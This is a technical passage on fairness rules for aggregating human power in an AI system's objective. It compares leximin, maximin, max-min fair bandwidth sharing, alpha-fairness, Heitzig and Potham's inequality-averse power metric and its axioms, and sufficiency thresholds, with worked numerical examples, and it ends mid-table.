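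D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, assume that a rule satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, and that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's levels in those two. If the rule may compare the sizes of people's gains but not their levels, it must be the sum rule. If it may compare levels but not gains, and must ignore unaffected people, it must be either leximin or its mirror image, leximax. Hardly anyone would choose leximax, because it gives absolute priority to the most powerful person. This argument for leximin does not assume Hammond equity.

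However, the argument needs a reason to disregard the size of gains. Sen finds the axiom that favours the worse-off of two people much more persuasive when only levels can be compared, because the complaint that a small gain has outweighed a huge loss then has no clear meaning. The complaint does have a meaning when power is measured in bits, since one more bit doubles the attainable goals for anyone. Leximin therefore ignores information that is available to a designer who trusts this unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves doubted that leximin's lighter informational demands were much of an advantage. They thought that once people's positions can be compared at all, leximin does not really make the necessary information easier to obtain.

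Unlike the sum rule, worst-off-first rules also require levels to be comparable between people. Suppose Ana has 2 bits and Ben has 6 in outcome F, while Ana has 3 and Ben has 4 in outcome G. Leximin ranks G higher. Now suppose the designers list Ana's goals in eight times as much detail, with each finer goal as attainable as the original. This raises her score by 3 bits in both outcomes without changing her life. Outcome F becomes (5, 6) and G becomes (6, 4), so leximin now ranks F higher. The sum rule ranks F higher both times, by 8 bits to 7 and then by 11 to 10, because adding the same amount to both totals cannot change their order.

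Leximin gives the same ranking whichever common scale is used to measure everyone's power, but its ranking can change if a system lists some people's goals more finely than others'. Summing power in bits is sensitive to the choice of scale but not to these differences in detail, at least when the extra detail multiplies all of a person's goals equally. Any reasonable rule needs some way to compare power between people. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if an anonymous rule's ranking never changes when each person's scale is changed separately, the rule must rank all outcomes equally.

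### Small differences and large reversals

Leximin does count losses to powerful people, but only if everyone with less power is exactly as well off as before. It ranks (2, 3, 8) below (2, 3, 9) because one person loses one bit of power and nobody gains. But it ranks (2.001, 3, 3) above (2, 3, 9), although the most powerful person goes from 512 attainable goals to 8 and the least powerful person's gain is too small to notice.

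Leximin's tie-breaking rule makes its ranking discontinuous. Compare the outcomes (1 + ε, 1 + ε) and (1, 100), where each number is one person's power in bits. Leximin prefers the equal outcome for any positive ε, however small, because the lowest power is then above 1. When ε is 0, the lowest figures tie, and leximin prefers (1, 100) because the second person has 99 more bits. An arbitrarily small change in one person's power can therefore determine whether the other person's much larger gain affects the ranking, which is a serious problem for a system that can only estimate power.

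Maximin avoids this reversal. Like leximin, it prefers (1 + ε, 1 + ε) for every positive ε, but it ranks the two outcomes equally when ε is 0. Bosmans and Ooghe prove that maximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, continuity and Hammond equity and favours any change that benefits everyone. A designer who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity must therefore choose between ignoring some gains that harm no one and allowing sudden reversals. Heitzig and Potham avoid both by giving up Hammond equity, and require a score that rises with every gain and changes smoothly. Like leximin, their objective is still anonymous and ignores unaffected people.

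Discontinuity also makes leximin hard to express as a score that an AI system could maximise. If three people have powers that are whole numbers from 0 to 9, sorting the powers from lowest to highest and reading them as the digits of one number gives such a score. Policies A, B and C then score 199, 222 and 233, which matches their leximin order. But when power can take any value on a continuous scale, no function can assign each outcome a single number that reproduces the leximin ranking, according to a proof cited in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018).

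The lecture notes describe a score that approximates leximin. It gives the lowest power a weight of 1, the second lowest α, the third α², and so on, and its ranking approaches leximin as α approaches 0. With α = 0.01, the outcome (1, 100) scores 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 2, so (1 + ε, 1 + ε) scores higher only if ε is more than about 0.98. With α = 0.0001, it scores higher if ε is more than about 0.01. A smaller α gives stronger priority to the least powerful person, but it also shrinks the differences in score that come from everyone else's power, which a system with noisy estimates could easily miss. An exact method works in stages, as network engineers do when they share out capacity. It first makes the lowest power as high as possible, then raises the next lowest without reducing the first.

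## Max-min fair sharing of network capacity as a precedent

Network engineers have used a worst-off-first rule for decades to divide limited capacity among senders of data. When traffic exceeds what a network can carry, its operators have to slow some senders down and decide by how much. Bertsekas and Gallager, in *Data Networks*, start from the idea that every sender is entitled to as much of the network as any other.

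Strict equality would waste capacity. Suppose three data flows share one link equally, and one of them also crosses a second link, which it shares with a fourth flow. Holding the fourth flow to 1/3 would leave a third of the second link idle without benefiting any other flow, so Bertsekas and Gallager give it 2/3. Under their rule, max-min fairness, no flow's rate can be raised without lowering the rate of another flow that has no more. According to *A Unified Framework for Max-Min and Min-Max Fairness with Applications* (Radunović and Le Boudec, 2006), the rule became popular for sharing bandwidth in ATM networks, an older technology, and then spread to many other kinds of network.

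### Progressive filling

Engineers find the max-min fair allocation by progressive filling, also known as water-filling. They raise the rates of all flows together from zero until some link is full, freeze the flows that cross it, and keep raising the others in the same way. Bertsekas and Gallager work through an example with five flows in which every link has capacity 1.

1. All five flows rise to 1/3. Three of them share a link, which is now full, so those three stop at 1/3.
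2. The other two rise to 2/3. One of them shares a link with a frozen flow, and 2/3 + 1/3 fills it, so this flow stops at 2/3.
3. The last flow has a link to itself and rises to 1.

Anyone can check the result without repeating the procedure. A link on a flow's route is its bottleneck if the link is full and no other flow on it has a higher rate. Bertsekas and Gallager prove that an allocation is max-min fair if and only if every flow has a bottleneck. If a flow has one, its rate can rise only by slowing another flow on that link, and none of those is faster. If it has none, every full link on its route carries a faster flow, so its rate could rise by taking a little capacity from those faster flows.

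The outcome depends on whether engineers equalise rates across routes or across senders. In an example from Radunović and Le Boudec, one sender has two routes to her destination and another has only one, which shares a link with one of the first sender's routes. Treating routes equally gives the first sender 1.5 units in total and the second 0.5, whereas treating senders equally gives them 1 unit each. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (2023) uses a bottleneck condition for such networks that compares senders' totals. An AI service that treated accounts equally would similarly favour anyone with two accounts.

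Engineers can also raise some rates faster than others. *Routing Games with Progressive Filling* (2013) describes variants that do this to give applications such as video a larger share. Engineers call these variants max-min fair too, so an AI company could use the term for a system that favoured its paying customers.

### When filling gives the leximin outcome

Leximin compares sorted lists of shares, while an allocation is max-min fair if nobody can gain unless someone who has no more than they do loses. Radunović and Le Boudec report that if a max-min fair allocation exists, it is the only one that leximin ranks first. Any other possible allocation changes some people's shares. Of the people whose shares change, take those who had the least under the max-min fair allocation. At least one of them must lose, because one can gain only if another loses. Everyone who had less than they did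 keeps the same share, so leximin ranks the other allocation lower.

The converse holds if the set of possible allocations is bounded, includes its boundary, and is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible allocations is also possible. If the leximin-best allocation were not max-min fair, some alternative would raise one person's share without lowering that of anyone with the same share or less. A mixture of the two allocations that gave the alternative a very small weight would also be possible. Under this mixture, she would gain, people at or below her original level would lose nothing, and people above her would lose so little that they stayed above her. The mixture would therefore rank higher under leximin, so the original allocation could not have been leximin-best.

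Without convexity, the small step may be impossible. Suppose an AI system can help build one clinic in either of two villages. A typical resident's power is 3 bits in the village with the clinic and 1 bit in the other, so the possible outcomes are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Neither is max-min fair, because the village with 1 bit could gain at the expense of the one with 3. Leximin still applies, and ranks the two outcomes as equally good. Tossing a coin would give each village an expected 2 bits, but the village that lost the toss would still have only 1.

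Radunović and Le Boudec use the same pair of numbers in one of their two counterexamples. In the other, the set includes (3, 1) and (1, 2). Leximin ranks (3, 1) first, but it is not max-min fair, because the second person could gain at the expense of the first, who has more. Their general algorithm, which maximises the lowest share, fixes it and moves on to the next, returns (1, 1) in both cases. Compared with (3, 1), that leaves the first person worse off and nobody better off. They consider such sets artificial and know of no real network that has one. An AI system that chooses among a few distinct policies could face such sets regularly, and it would be safer comparing sorted lists of powers than using the staged algorithm.

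Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for a max-min fair outcome to exist. Radunović and Le Boudec prove that one also exists when the set of possible allocations is convex and each person's share is converted into an outcome by its own continuous, increasing function. This covers an AI system that divides computing time among people whose power depends only on how much time they get, but not cases where one person's power also depends on what others receive, as when they compete for the same job.

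Where a max-min fair outcome exists, progressive filling always finds it if any one person's share can be reduced without changing anyone else's. Economists call this condition free disposal. Without it, filling sometimes still works but can fail. Radunović and Le Boudec give an example from a related problem, in which two servers must deliver at least 7 units between them and the aim is to keep the busier server's load as low as possible. The second server can deliver at most 3 units. Filling fails because equal loads would have to be at least 3.5 each, but their general algorithm finds the right answer, (4, 3). Individual power often lacks free disposal too. For example, a street light widens the options of everyone who lives nearby, and it can't be dimmed for just one of them.

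### Two links and three flows

A small network shows how max-min fairness differs from other allocation rules. Two links, each of capacity 1, are connected in series. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have rate 1 − x, for a total rate of 2 − x.

| Objective | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
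| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Maximising total throughput gives the long flow no capacity, because every unit it sends displaces two units of other traffic. Massoulié and Roberts (2000), in *Bandwidth sharing and admission control for elastic traffic*, call this a significant drawback of the approach. Max-min fairness gives all three flows equal rates, but the total is a quarter below the maximum.

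The mathematician Frank Kelly proposed proportional fairness as an alternative. An allocation is proportionally fair if no other possible allocation makes the percentage changes in people's rates add up to more than zero. The max-min allocation in this example fails that test, because moving from 1/2 each to the proportionally fair rates cuts the long flow's rate by a third but raises both short flows' rates by a third. The proportionally fair allocation also maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, so it suits people who value each doubling of their rate equally.

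Bertsekas and Gallager give a reason to favour the same split. Under max-min fairness, the long flow occupies half of each link, so it uses twice as much of the network as either short flow. At a rate of 1/3, it uses 2/3 of a unit in all, the same as each short flow. Whether this is fairer depends on whether people have a claim to equal results or to equal resources. The long flow is like Sen's disabled man, who needs more resources to do the same things, so Sen's objection to Rawls also applies to proportional fairness.

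Kelly's proposal also had a practical advantage. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, showed that if senders raise their rates by small steps and cut them by a proportion when the network is congested, the rates settle at a proportionally fair optimum. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, point out that max-min fairness needs information about the whole network, but they also designed protocols that come arbitrarily close to it using only what senders can observe.

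Massoulié and Roberts found that proportional fairness is preferable in a row of links if the same flows continue indefinitely, but that max-min is preferable if transfers start at random and end when they finish. They also found that, on a single busy link carrying documents as uneven in size as those on the web, always sending the document with the least left to transfer gave shorter response times for documents of all sizes than equal sharing did. Equal sharing at every moment can therefore make everyone wait longer. An AI system that compares long-term policies is less exposed to this problem than one that rebalances people's options from minute to minute, because individual power includes what a person could attain later.

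### One scale from the sum rule to max-min

Mo and Walrand place all three objectives in one family, known as α-fairness. The network maximises the sum of U(x) over everyone's rate x, where

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1−α), or log x when α = 1

Setting α to 0 gives the largest total, and α = 1 gives proportional fairness. As α grows, the result approaches max-min fairness. In the two-link network, the long flow's rate is 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)), which is about 0.41 for α = 2 and about 0.48 for α = 10. Princeton University's lecture slides *TCP Congestion Control* call the case α = 2 "harmonic-mean fair" because it maximises the harmonic mean of the rates.

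The differences widen as the long flow crosses more links. With 100 links in a row and a short flow on each, max-min still gives the long flow 1/2, which reduces the total from 100 to 50.5. With α = 2, the long flow gets 1/11 and the total is 91. Proportional fairness gives the long flow less than 1/100.

Heitzig and Potham's objective belongs to the same family. It gives an outcome the score

P = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

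where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi), the inequality-aversion parameter, is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective favours the less powerful. Write x_h = 2^(I_h) for a person's power counted in goals instead of bits. The score becomes −log2 Σ_h x_h^(−ξ). If α = 1 + ξ, the α-fair total is −(1/ξ) Σ_h x_h^(−ξ). Both figures rise exactly when Σ_h x_h^(−ξ) falls, so they rank all outcomes identically.

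Setting ξ = 1 therefore corresponds to α = 2. If each unit of capacity in the two-link network put 1,000 goals within reach, the objective would give the person on the long route about 414 goals (8.7 bits) and each of the others about 586 (9.2 bits). As ξ approaches 0, α approaches 1 and the ranking approaches that of the sum rule, because adding up bits means adding up the logarithms of goals. The sum rule over individual power is Kelly's proportional fairness applied to attainable goals, and every positive ξ favours the less powerful more strongly than the sum rule does.

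AI researchers have already used the formula in training. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the expected rewards of several learning agents, so that an agent with low expected rewards counts for more.

### Differences between bandwidth and power

Engineers can divide bandwidth almost as finely as they like, but many sources of power, such as a passport, cannot be divided. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (Leshem, 2023) considers indivisible resources, such as radio channels, whose value to each user is unknown at first. Several allocations typically achieve the highest possible minimum, so users who cannot communicate have difficulty settling on the same one. AI systems serving different people in the same city could have a similar problem.

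Networks also have remedies that a society lacks. An overloaded network can refuse new connections, and Massoulié and Roberts recommend doing so to keep the existing ones usable, but an AI system cannot leave people out just because there are too many of them. When a flow can go no faster, its rate stays fixed while the others keep rising, which is easier to accept for a file transfer than for a person whom nobody can help. Networks can also recover from mistakes more easily. Bertsekas and Gallager describe an algorithm whose rates can fluctuate before they settle and temporarily overload some links. The sender can resend lost data, but a person who loses power during such an adjustment may never regain it.

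Measurement is a more serious difference. An engineer knows each link's capacity and can count the data that crosses it, so a full link is easy to recognise. Nobody can directly observe that a person's power has reached its limit. To show that the least powerful person cannot gain except at the expense of someone with no more power, an AI system would have to know what every other policy would do for her. A small error in estimating her power could also make the system prioritise the wrong person.

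Unlike bandwidth, a person's measured power, I_h, depends on the AI system's list of possible goals and its predictions of how people would pursue them. If the system raised its estimate of a person's skill, her measured power would rise and she could lose her priority, even though she could do no more than before.

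## The Heitzig–Potham objective, a strong but limited priority

Network engineers choose α to suit their traffic. Heitzig and Potham derived the same family of formulas from requirements about people. They worried mainly that AI systems would disempower humans, so they wanted a rule that strongly discourages inequality in power and gives very powerful people little weight.

Their score for an outcome, as before, is

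P = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

The term 2^(−ξ I_h) is a penalty for person h's lack of power. With ξ = 1, the penalty is 1 for someone with 0 bits of power, 1/2 for 1 bit, and 1/4 for 2 bits. The outcome with the smallest total penalty ranks highest. The negative logarithm only reverses the order, so that a higher P is better. P is negative when the penalties add up to more than 1.

At ξ = 1, a tiny gain in bits counts 256 times as much for someone with 1 bit of power as for someone with 9 bits. The difference is smaller between people with similar power. If an AI system takes away one of a person's 100 attainable goals, it can make up for this by giving two more goals to someone else who has 100, or five more to someone who has 200.

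The table applies the objective to the three policies from the earlier example. It shows P divided by ξ, which keeps the rows comparable.

| ξ | A (1, 9, 9) | B (2, 2, 2) | C (2, 3, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | −1.17 | −0.54 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.00 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.71 | C, B, A |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.00 | C, B, A |

At ξ = 0.5, the ranking is the same as the sum rule's. At ξ = 1, C ranks slightly above A, and A still ranks above B because two people's very large gains outweigh one person's missing bit. Once ξ passes about 1.58, B ranks above A and the ranking matches leximin's.

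The priority for the least powerful person is limited because the number of people affected also matters. Leximin would put C above A even if a million more people had 9 bits under A and 3 bits under C. At ξ = 1, adding one such person puts A first. To keep C first with the extra million people, ξ would have to be about 10.

### The axioms and what they imply

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from these axioms:

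- Individualism: the score depends only on the list of individual powers.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has which level of power.
- Continuity and strict increase: the score changes smoothly with each person's power and rises whenever anyone's power rises.
- Independence: if someone has the same power in two outcomes, that person's level does not affect which outcome ranks higher.
- Disempowerment focus: adding a person whose power is unlimited does not change the score.
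- Delay invariance: if everyone's chances of attaining every goal shrink by the same factor, as when everything happens later, the ranking stays the same.
- Inequality aversion: this is the Pigou–Dalton principle, applied to power in bits.
- Limited trade-off: when two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one of them that no gain to the other can make up for.
- Composition additivity: when a single person faces two unconnected situations, the score for both together is the sum of the two separate scores.

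The objective measures power person by person, so it leaves out power that people hold only as a group. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would also measure how well each group could attain collective goals. Such a measure might capture what Bales calls disenfranchisement, but the number of groups to measure doubles with each person added.

As noted earlier, strict increase rules out maximin and continuity rules out leximin.

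The derivation then takes five steps.

1. By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, a score that satisfies the axioms from individualism to independence must have the form P = F(Σ_h f(I_h)), where f and F are continuous and strictly increasing. Each person contributes a separate amount, and the system adds the amounts up.
2. Disempowerment focus makes f approach zero as a person's power grows. Since f always increases, it must be negative at every finite level of power, which is why each contribution is a penalty.
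3. Multiplying everyone's goal-attainment capabilities by a common factor subtracts the same number of bits from everyone. A factor of 0.9 costs each person about 0.3 bits if ζ = 2. The ranking has to survive any such shift, and apart from constants only three kinds of f allow that: x, 2^(ξx) and −2^(−ξx).
4. Inequality aversion selects −2^(−ξx). The function x gives the sum rule, which is indifferent to transfers, and 2^(ξx) favours people who already have more. Limited trade-off selects the same function, because with either of the others a large enough gain to one person could make up for any loss to another.
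5. Composition additivity makes F a negative logarithm. For a single person, P is then simply ξ times her individual power.

Heitzig and Potham assume more than the fourth step requires. Disempowerment focus already excludes the sum rule and 2^(ξx), because a function that rises without limit cannot approach zero. A designer who accepts the other axioms has therefore accepted priority for the less powerful even without inequality aversion. Someone who favours the sum rule should object to disempowerment focus, and could reasonably say that adding an enormously powerful person to a population adds a great deal of power to it.

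Composition additivity matters less for comparing distributions at one moment, because any decreasing function of the total penalty would rank them the same way. Heitzig and Potham restrict the property to a single person because it fails for several. Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 and 3 bits in one situation and 3 and 1 bits in another. At ξ = 1, P is about 0.68 in each situation, which sums to about 1.36. But P is 3 for the two situations together, because each person then has 4 bits and there is no inequality.

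The objective satisfies anonymity and the strong Pareto principle but is not leximin, so by Hammond's theorem it must violate Hammond equity. In the earlier illustration of that condition, an outcome changes from (1, 9) to (1.01, 1.1), so the worse-off person gains 0.01 bits and the other loses 7.9. At ξ = 1, this change raises the total penalty from 0.50 to 0.96, so the objective ranks the new outcome as worse. The change would lower the penalty only if ξ were above about 26.

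### Approaching the worst-off-first rules

As ξ grows, P/ξ approaches the lowest individual power. Suppose there are n people and the least powerful has m bits. That person's penalty is 2^(−ξm), and nobody's is larger, so the total lies between 2^(−ξm) and n times 2^(−ξm). Taking negative logarithms and dividing by ξ gives

m − (log2 n)/ξ ≤ P/ξ ≤ m

The gap on the left shrinks to zero as ξ grows. With eight billion people, log2 n is about 33, so P/ξ could be up to 33 bits below the lowest power at ξ = 1, 1 bit below at ξ = 33, and 0.1 bits below at ξ = 330.

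The score therefore approaches maximin's, but the objective still breaks maximin's ties at every finite ξ. For example, C always beats B, even though both have a lowest power of 2. For any pair of outcomes, a large enough ξ gives the leximin ranking, because penalties that appear in both outcomes cancel and the lowest level at which the outcomes differ then outweighs the rest. The ξ required grows without limit as the difference at that level shrinks. No single value of ξ reproduces leximin for every pair, because P is continuous and leximin is not.

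The axioms require only that ξ be positive, so they leave most of the ethical disagreement to the choice of one number.

### Protecting a person's last bit

According to Heitzig and Potham, ξ sets how strongly the objective protects a person's last bit of choice. They state this precisely in Corollary 4.1. Suppose one person and k others each have 1 bit, meaning a choice between two goals. If k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, taking away the one person's last bit lowers P, however much power the others gain.

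The proof compares total penalties. At 1 bit each, the k + 1 people have a total penalty of (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 when k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. If one person instead has 0 bits, her penalty alone is 1. The others' penalties, however small, are above zero, so the total exceeds 1 and the outcome ranks lower.

The protection is fairly weak at low values of ξ. At ξ = 1, one other person's gain cannot outweigh the loss, but the gains of two others can if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2 bits, or from two attainable goals to more than four. The table shows how this changes with the number of others.

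| Others who start at 1 bit | Lowest ξ that protects the last bit against any gain | Level each must exceed to outweigh the loss at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No level is enough |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 3.46 | 1.15 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1.0014 bits |
| 8 billion | 32.9 | 1.0000000002 bits |

At ξ = 1, the objective can justify leaving someone with no choice at all if a thousand other people each gain about 1/700 of a bit. Protecting that person against the gains of everyone else on Earth requires ξ to be about 33.

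These figures assume that the others start at 1 bit. If someone else starts lower, the protection can fail at any ξ. For example, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 2) always raises P. If the others start higher, their remaining penalties are smaller, so their gains can raise P by less. At ξ = 1, the loss of a person's last bit can't be outweighed by any gains to 256 others who start at 9 bits, or to eight billion others who start at 34 bits. Whether real people would score that high depends on how finely the system lists goals.

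However, the formula treats the last bit of power like any other. If people start with equal power, no gains to k others can make up for one person's loss of log2(k + 1)/ξ bits or more, whatever the starting level. At ξ = 1, for example, no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for someone's fall from 512 attainable goals to 256, or from two to one. This follows from delay invariance, which makes the ranking depend on differences in bits and not on absolute levels.

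A similar calculation determines how an AI system would share resources. Heitzig and Potham expect it to divide them equally between two people unless power rises very steeply with resources. Suppose m units of computing time give a person m² bits of power. With one unit to share at ξ = 1, the system gives it all to one person, because the objective ranks powers of 1 and 0 bits above 1/4 bit each. With two units, the system splits them equally, because the objective ranks 1 bit each above 4 and 0. Compared with an equal split, giving everything to one person would leave the other with a quarter of a bit less power in the first case and a whole bit less in the second. Maximin and leximin would split the resource equally in both cases.

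A large ξ also has a drawback in small groups. At ξ = 33, if a person loses about 0.03 bits, or 2% of her attainable goals, no gain to one equally powerful person could offset the loss. The parameter ξ determines both how well individuals are protected from crowds and the rate of exchange between two people, and a value that suits one purpose can be far too high or too low for the other. With ξ = 2, a household robot would protect each member's last bit against three others at the same level, but a system that served a whole country would offer that person almost no protection.

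### The defence from minimal individual rights

Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms might seem extreme, and point to the large aversion to inequality in Corollary 4.1. They believe the idea of minimal individual rights can justify this aversion, and cite *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* by Pattanaik and Suzumura (1996).

In this branch of economics, a right gives someone the final say over certain matters. *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura 2007) describes a protected sphere in which a person gets their way whatever others think. *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara 2003) calls a social procedure minimally libertarian if it gives everyone complete autonomy over purely personal matters, such as whether to wear a blue shirt or a red one. Someone who controlled only this choice of shirt would have exactly one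 bit of power. If everyone else has at least one bit too, and ξ is large enough for the population, the objective never trades her bit away for others' gains.

The analogy supports some protected minimum, but it fits the formula only loosely. A right of this kind holds however many people would benefit from overriding it, but the protection in Corollary 4.1 lapses once k exceeds 2^ξ − 1. A right also protects control over particular matters, whereas an AI system could take away someone's control over whether she leaves the house, give her a choice between two television channels instead, and leave her measured power unchanged. The formula also protects a person's ninth bit of power from an equally powerful person as firmly as it protects her first, so a defence based on a bare minimum explains only part of what the formula does.

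Rights theorists also differ from Heitzig and Potham about who should settle the matter. Pattanaik and Suzumura consider people's preferences over outcomes together with the procedures that produced them, which gives individuals' views a role in deciding who gets which rights. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of smoking in a public space, where a smoker and a non-smoker each claim the final say and neither claim has obvious priority without a prior agreement. Heitzig and Potham's objective would settle the dispute by comparing the effects on measured power, using a value of ξ chosen by the designers. People would have a say only if they were allowed to help choose ξ or the list of goals.

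Suzumura discusses Sen's proof that even mild individual rights can conflict with the principle that society should follow unanimous preferences. Because the objective depends on power rather than preferences, its respect for gains and its protection against losses cannot conflict in this way. The drawback is that it treats an increase in someone's power as an improvement even if everyone, including that person, would prefer to do without it.

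Suzumura also connects rights and maximin, but he uses concern for the worst-off to limit rights, whereas Heitzig and Potham use rights to justify that concern. Suzumura shows that a modified version of individual rights becomes compatible with the principle of following unanimous preferences if a Rawlsian maximin test limits how people may exercise those rights.

### Changes since the 2025 version

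The 2025 version of the proposal already aimed at what Heitzig and Potham called an inequality- and risk-averse aggregate of human power. At that stage they derived the penalty formula by assuming that aversion to inequality is equally strong at every level of power. They then set ξ to 1, the lowest value at which no gain to one other person can make up for the loss of someone's last binary choice. Their gridworld test had only one simulated person, so it provided no evidence about aggregation across people.

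The 2026 version replaces that assumption with the axioms, which improves the derivation, but it doesn't give designers a recommended value for ξ, the most important parameter. It also extends the result about the last bit from one other person to k others, which shows how little ξ = 1 protects anyone in a large population.

The outer part of the formula also changed. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham raised the total penalty to a power η, which made the system averse to uneven power over time. They now take the logarithm of the total, apply η when they combine different moments, and use a separate parameter for risk. If ξ is the same, the two versions rank distributions at a single moment identically, because both scores fall as the total penalty rises.

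Both versions combine people's powers at each moment before combining moments, so they do not distinguish lasting inequality from taking turns. Suppose Ana has 1 bit and Ben has 3 in two successive periods. If they swapped places in the second period, P would be unchanged in each period, and so would the value of the objective. Heitzig and Potham sketch an alternative that first calculates each person's power over a lifetime and then combines the lifetimes. If ξ is 2, the other parameters are 1 and there is no discounting, the alternative gives taking turns a higher value. They prefer their own order mainly for practical reasons. It gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment, which they want for studying the balance between generations and between humans and AI systems, and it makes standard learning methods easier to apply.

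Heitzig and Potham also suggest using the measure as a limit on an AI system that otherwise helps a particular user. The system could take an action only if the expected long-term score were at least as high as if today's level of P continued forever. This would stop a user from ordering the system to reduce humanity's aggregate power, but the system could still take power from one person whenever the gains to others were large enough, under the formula, to compensate.

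## Sufficiency thresholds, or enough power for everyone

The objective that Heitzig and Potham propose does not single out any level of power. Many philosophers, however, are sufficientarians, who think justice requires that everyone has enough, not that the worst-off person has as much as possible. Applied to power, this means choosing a sufficiency threshold, a level of power that every individual should reach and above which priority for the less powerful weakens or ends.

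The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a "doctrine of sufficiency" for money in 1987 and republished the argument in *On Inequality* (2015). He argued that economic inequality is not objectionable in itself, and that if everyone had enough money, it would be of no special concern that some people had more. If we apply this view to power and 1 bit is enough, there is nothing wrong with the earlier policy A (1, 9, 9), although maximin and leximin both rank it below B (2, 2, 2) and C (2, 3, 3).

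Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, gives another argument for a threshold. He thinks that priority for the worse-off has some advantages over equality but lacks a foundation, which he finds in the compassion an impartial spectator would feel for people who are badly off. Because the spectator feels no compassion for people who are doing well, the priority stops once nobody is badly off. In Crisp's best-known example, set in Beverly Hills, the choice is between benefiting rich people and benefiting even richer ones. Maximin would give absolute priority to the less rich group, but Crisp thinks they have no special claim.

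### Whether anything matters above the threshold

The philosopher Paula Casal split the sufficiency view into two claims in 2007. *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises her article, describing the positive thesis as the claim that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, and the negative thesis as the denial that certain further requirements matter. Casal concludes that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

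An AI system that followed both theses would have the same trouble with ties as maximin. With a threshold of 2 bits, for example, it would rank B and C equally. A designer who accepts only the positive thesis can break the tie with the sum rule or the Heitzig–Potham objective.

Timmer (2021) observes that philosophers define sufficientarianism by combining two of three theses. The third, which Liam Shields defends, is the shift thesis, that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough. *Why not More Equality?* points out that someone can be agnostic about inequality above the threshold without being indifferent to it, and classes Shields as agnostic. An agnostic designer could guarantee everyone the threshold and leave the distribution of power above it to users, markets and elections.

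How much priority to give people below the threshold is a separate question. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* (2010), Karl Widerquist objects to absolute priority, under which small benefits above the threshold can never outweigh relief below it. He argues that rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will always push some people below the threshold, so society would have to spend all its discretionary resources on harder and harder cases, and nobody else could rise above the minimum. Leximin has a similar problem. A threshold avoids it only if everyone can reach the threshold, or if priority below it is strong but limited.

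### Counting people and measuring shortfalls

"Everyone should have enough" does not tell an AI system what to do when it cannot bring everyone up to the threshold. Write T for the threshold and s_h for person h's shortfall, which is T − I_h for someone below the threshold and zero for everyone else. The system could minimise any of these:

- the headcount, which is the number of people whose shortfall is above zero
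- the total shortfall, Σ_h s_h
- the squared shortfall, Σ_h s_h²

Economists use the same formulas to measure poverty, and these formulas can give very different results. Suppose three people have 0, 1 and 1 bits of power, the threshold is 2 bits, and an AI system can hand out two more bits in whole units.

| Use of the two bits | Result | People below 2 bits | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
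|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| One to each person at 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One to the person at 0, one to a person at 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both to the person at 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A system that minimises the number of people below the threshold leaves the least powerful person with nothing, because the other two need less power to reach it. It would even take one person's only bit so that another could have 2, which is the reverse of what the Pigou–Dalton principle recommends. Frankfurt favoured getting as many people as possible up to the threshold when there is not enough for everyone, and critics have attacked him for it.

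Total shortfall ranks all three uses of the bits equally. Squared shortfall, like leximin, ranks helping the person at 0 highest. If the system could divide the bits further, squared shortfall and leximin would both give everyone 4/3 bits. Squared shortfall weights a small gain in proportion to how far the person is below the threshold, so the gain counts twice as much for someone two bits short as for someone one bit short.

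Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes the basic idea of sufficiency as giving at least some priority to benefiting a badly off person over a well-off one. Total and squared shortfall always do this, but the headcount does not, because raising someone from 0 bits to 1 leaves it unchanged when the threshold is 2.

Minimising squared shortfall, unlike leximin, gives only limited priority to people with less power. Raising someone from 0 to 0.1 bits reduces the squared shortfall by 0.39, but raising someone from 1 to 1.25 bits reduces it by 0.44, so the system would choose the second. A higher exponent strengthens the priority, and in the limit the system minimises the largest shortfall, which is maximin up to the threshold.

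The unit also affects the results. Measured in attainable goals, the threshold is 4 and the three people start with 1, 2 and 2. Total shortfall falls to 3 if the two people at 2 goals get one bit each, but only to 4 if the person at 1 goal gets one or both bits. Minimising total shortfall therefore leaves the worst-off person where she is, whereas these options tied when power was measured in bits. Minimising squared shortfall still favours helping her, but only narrowly, since the total is 8 if she is helped and 9 if she is not.

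The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of formula. This table gives the top-ranked policy among A, B and C.

| Threshold (bits) | Headcount | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
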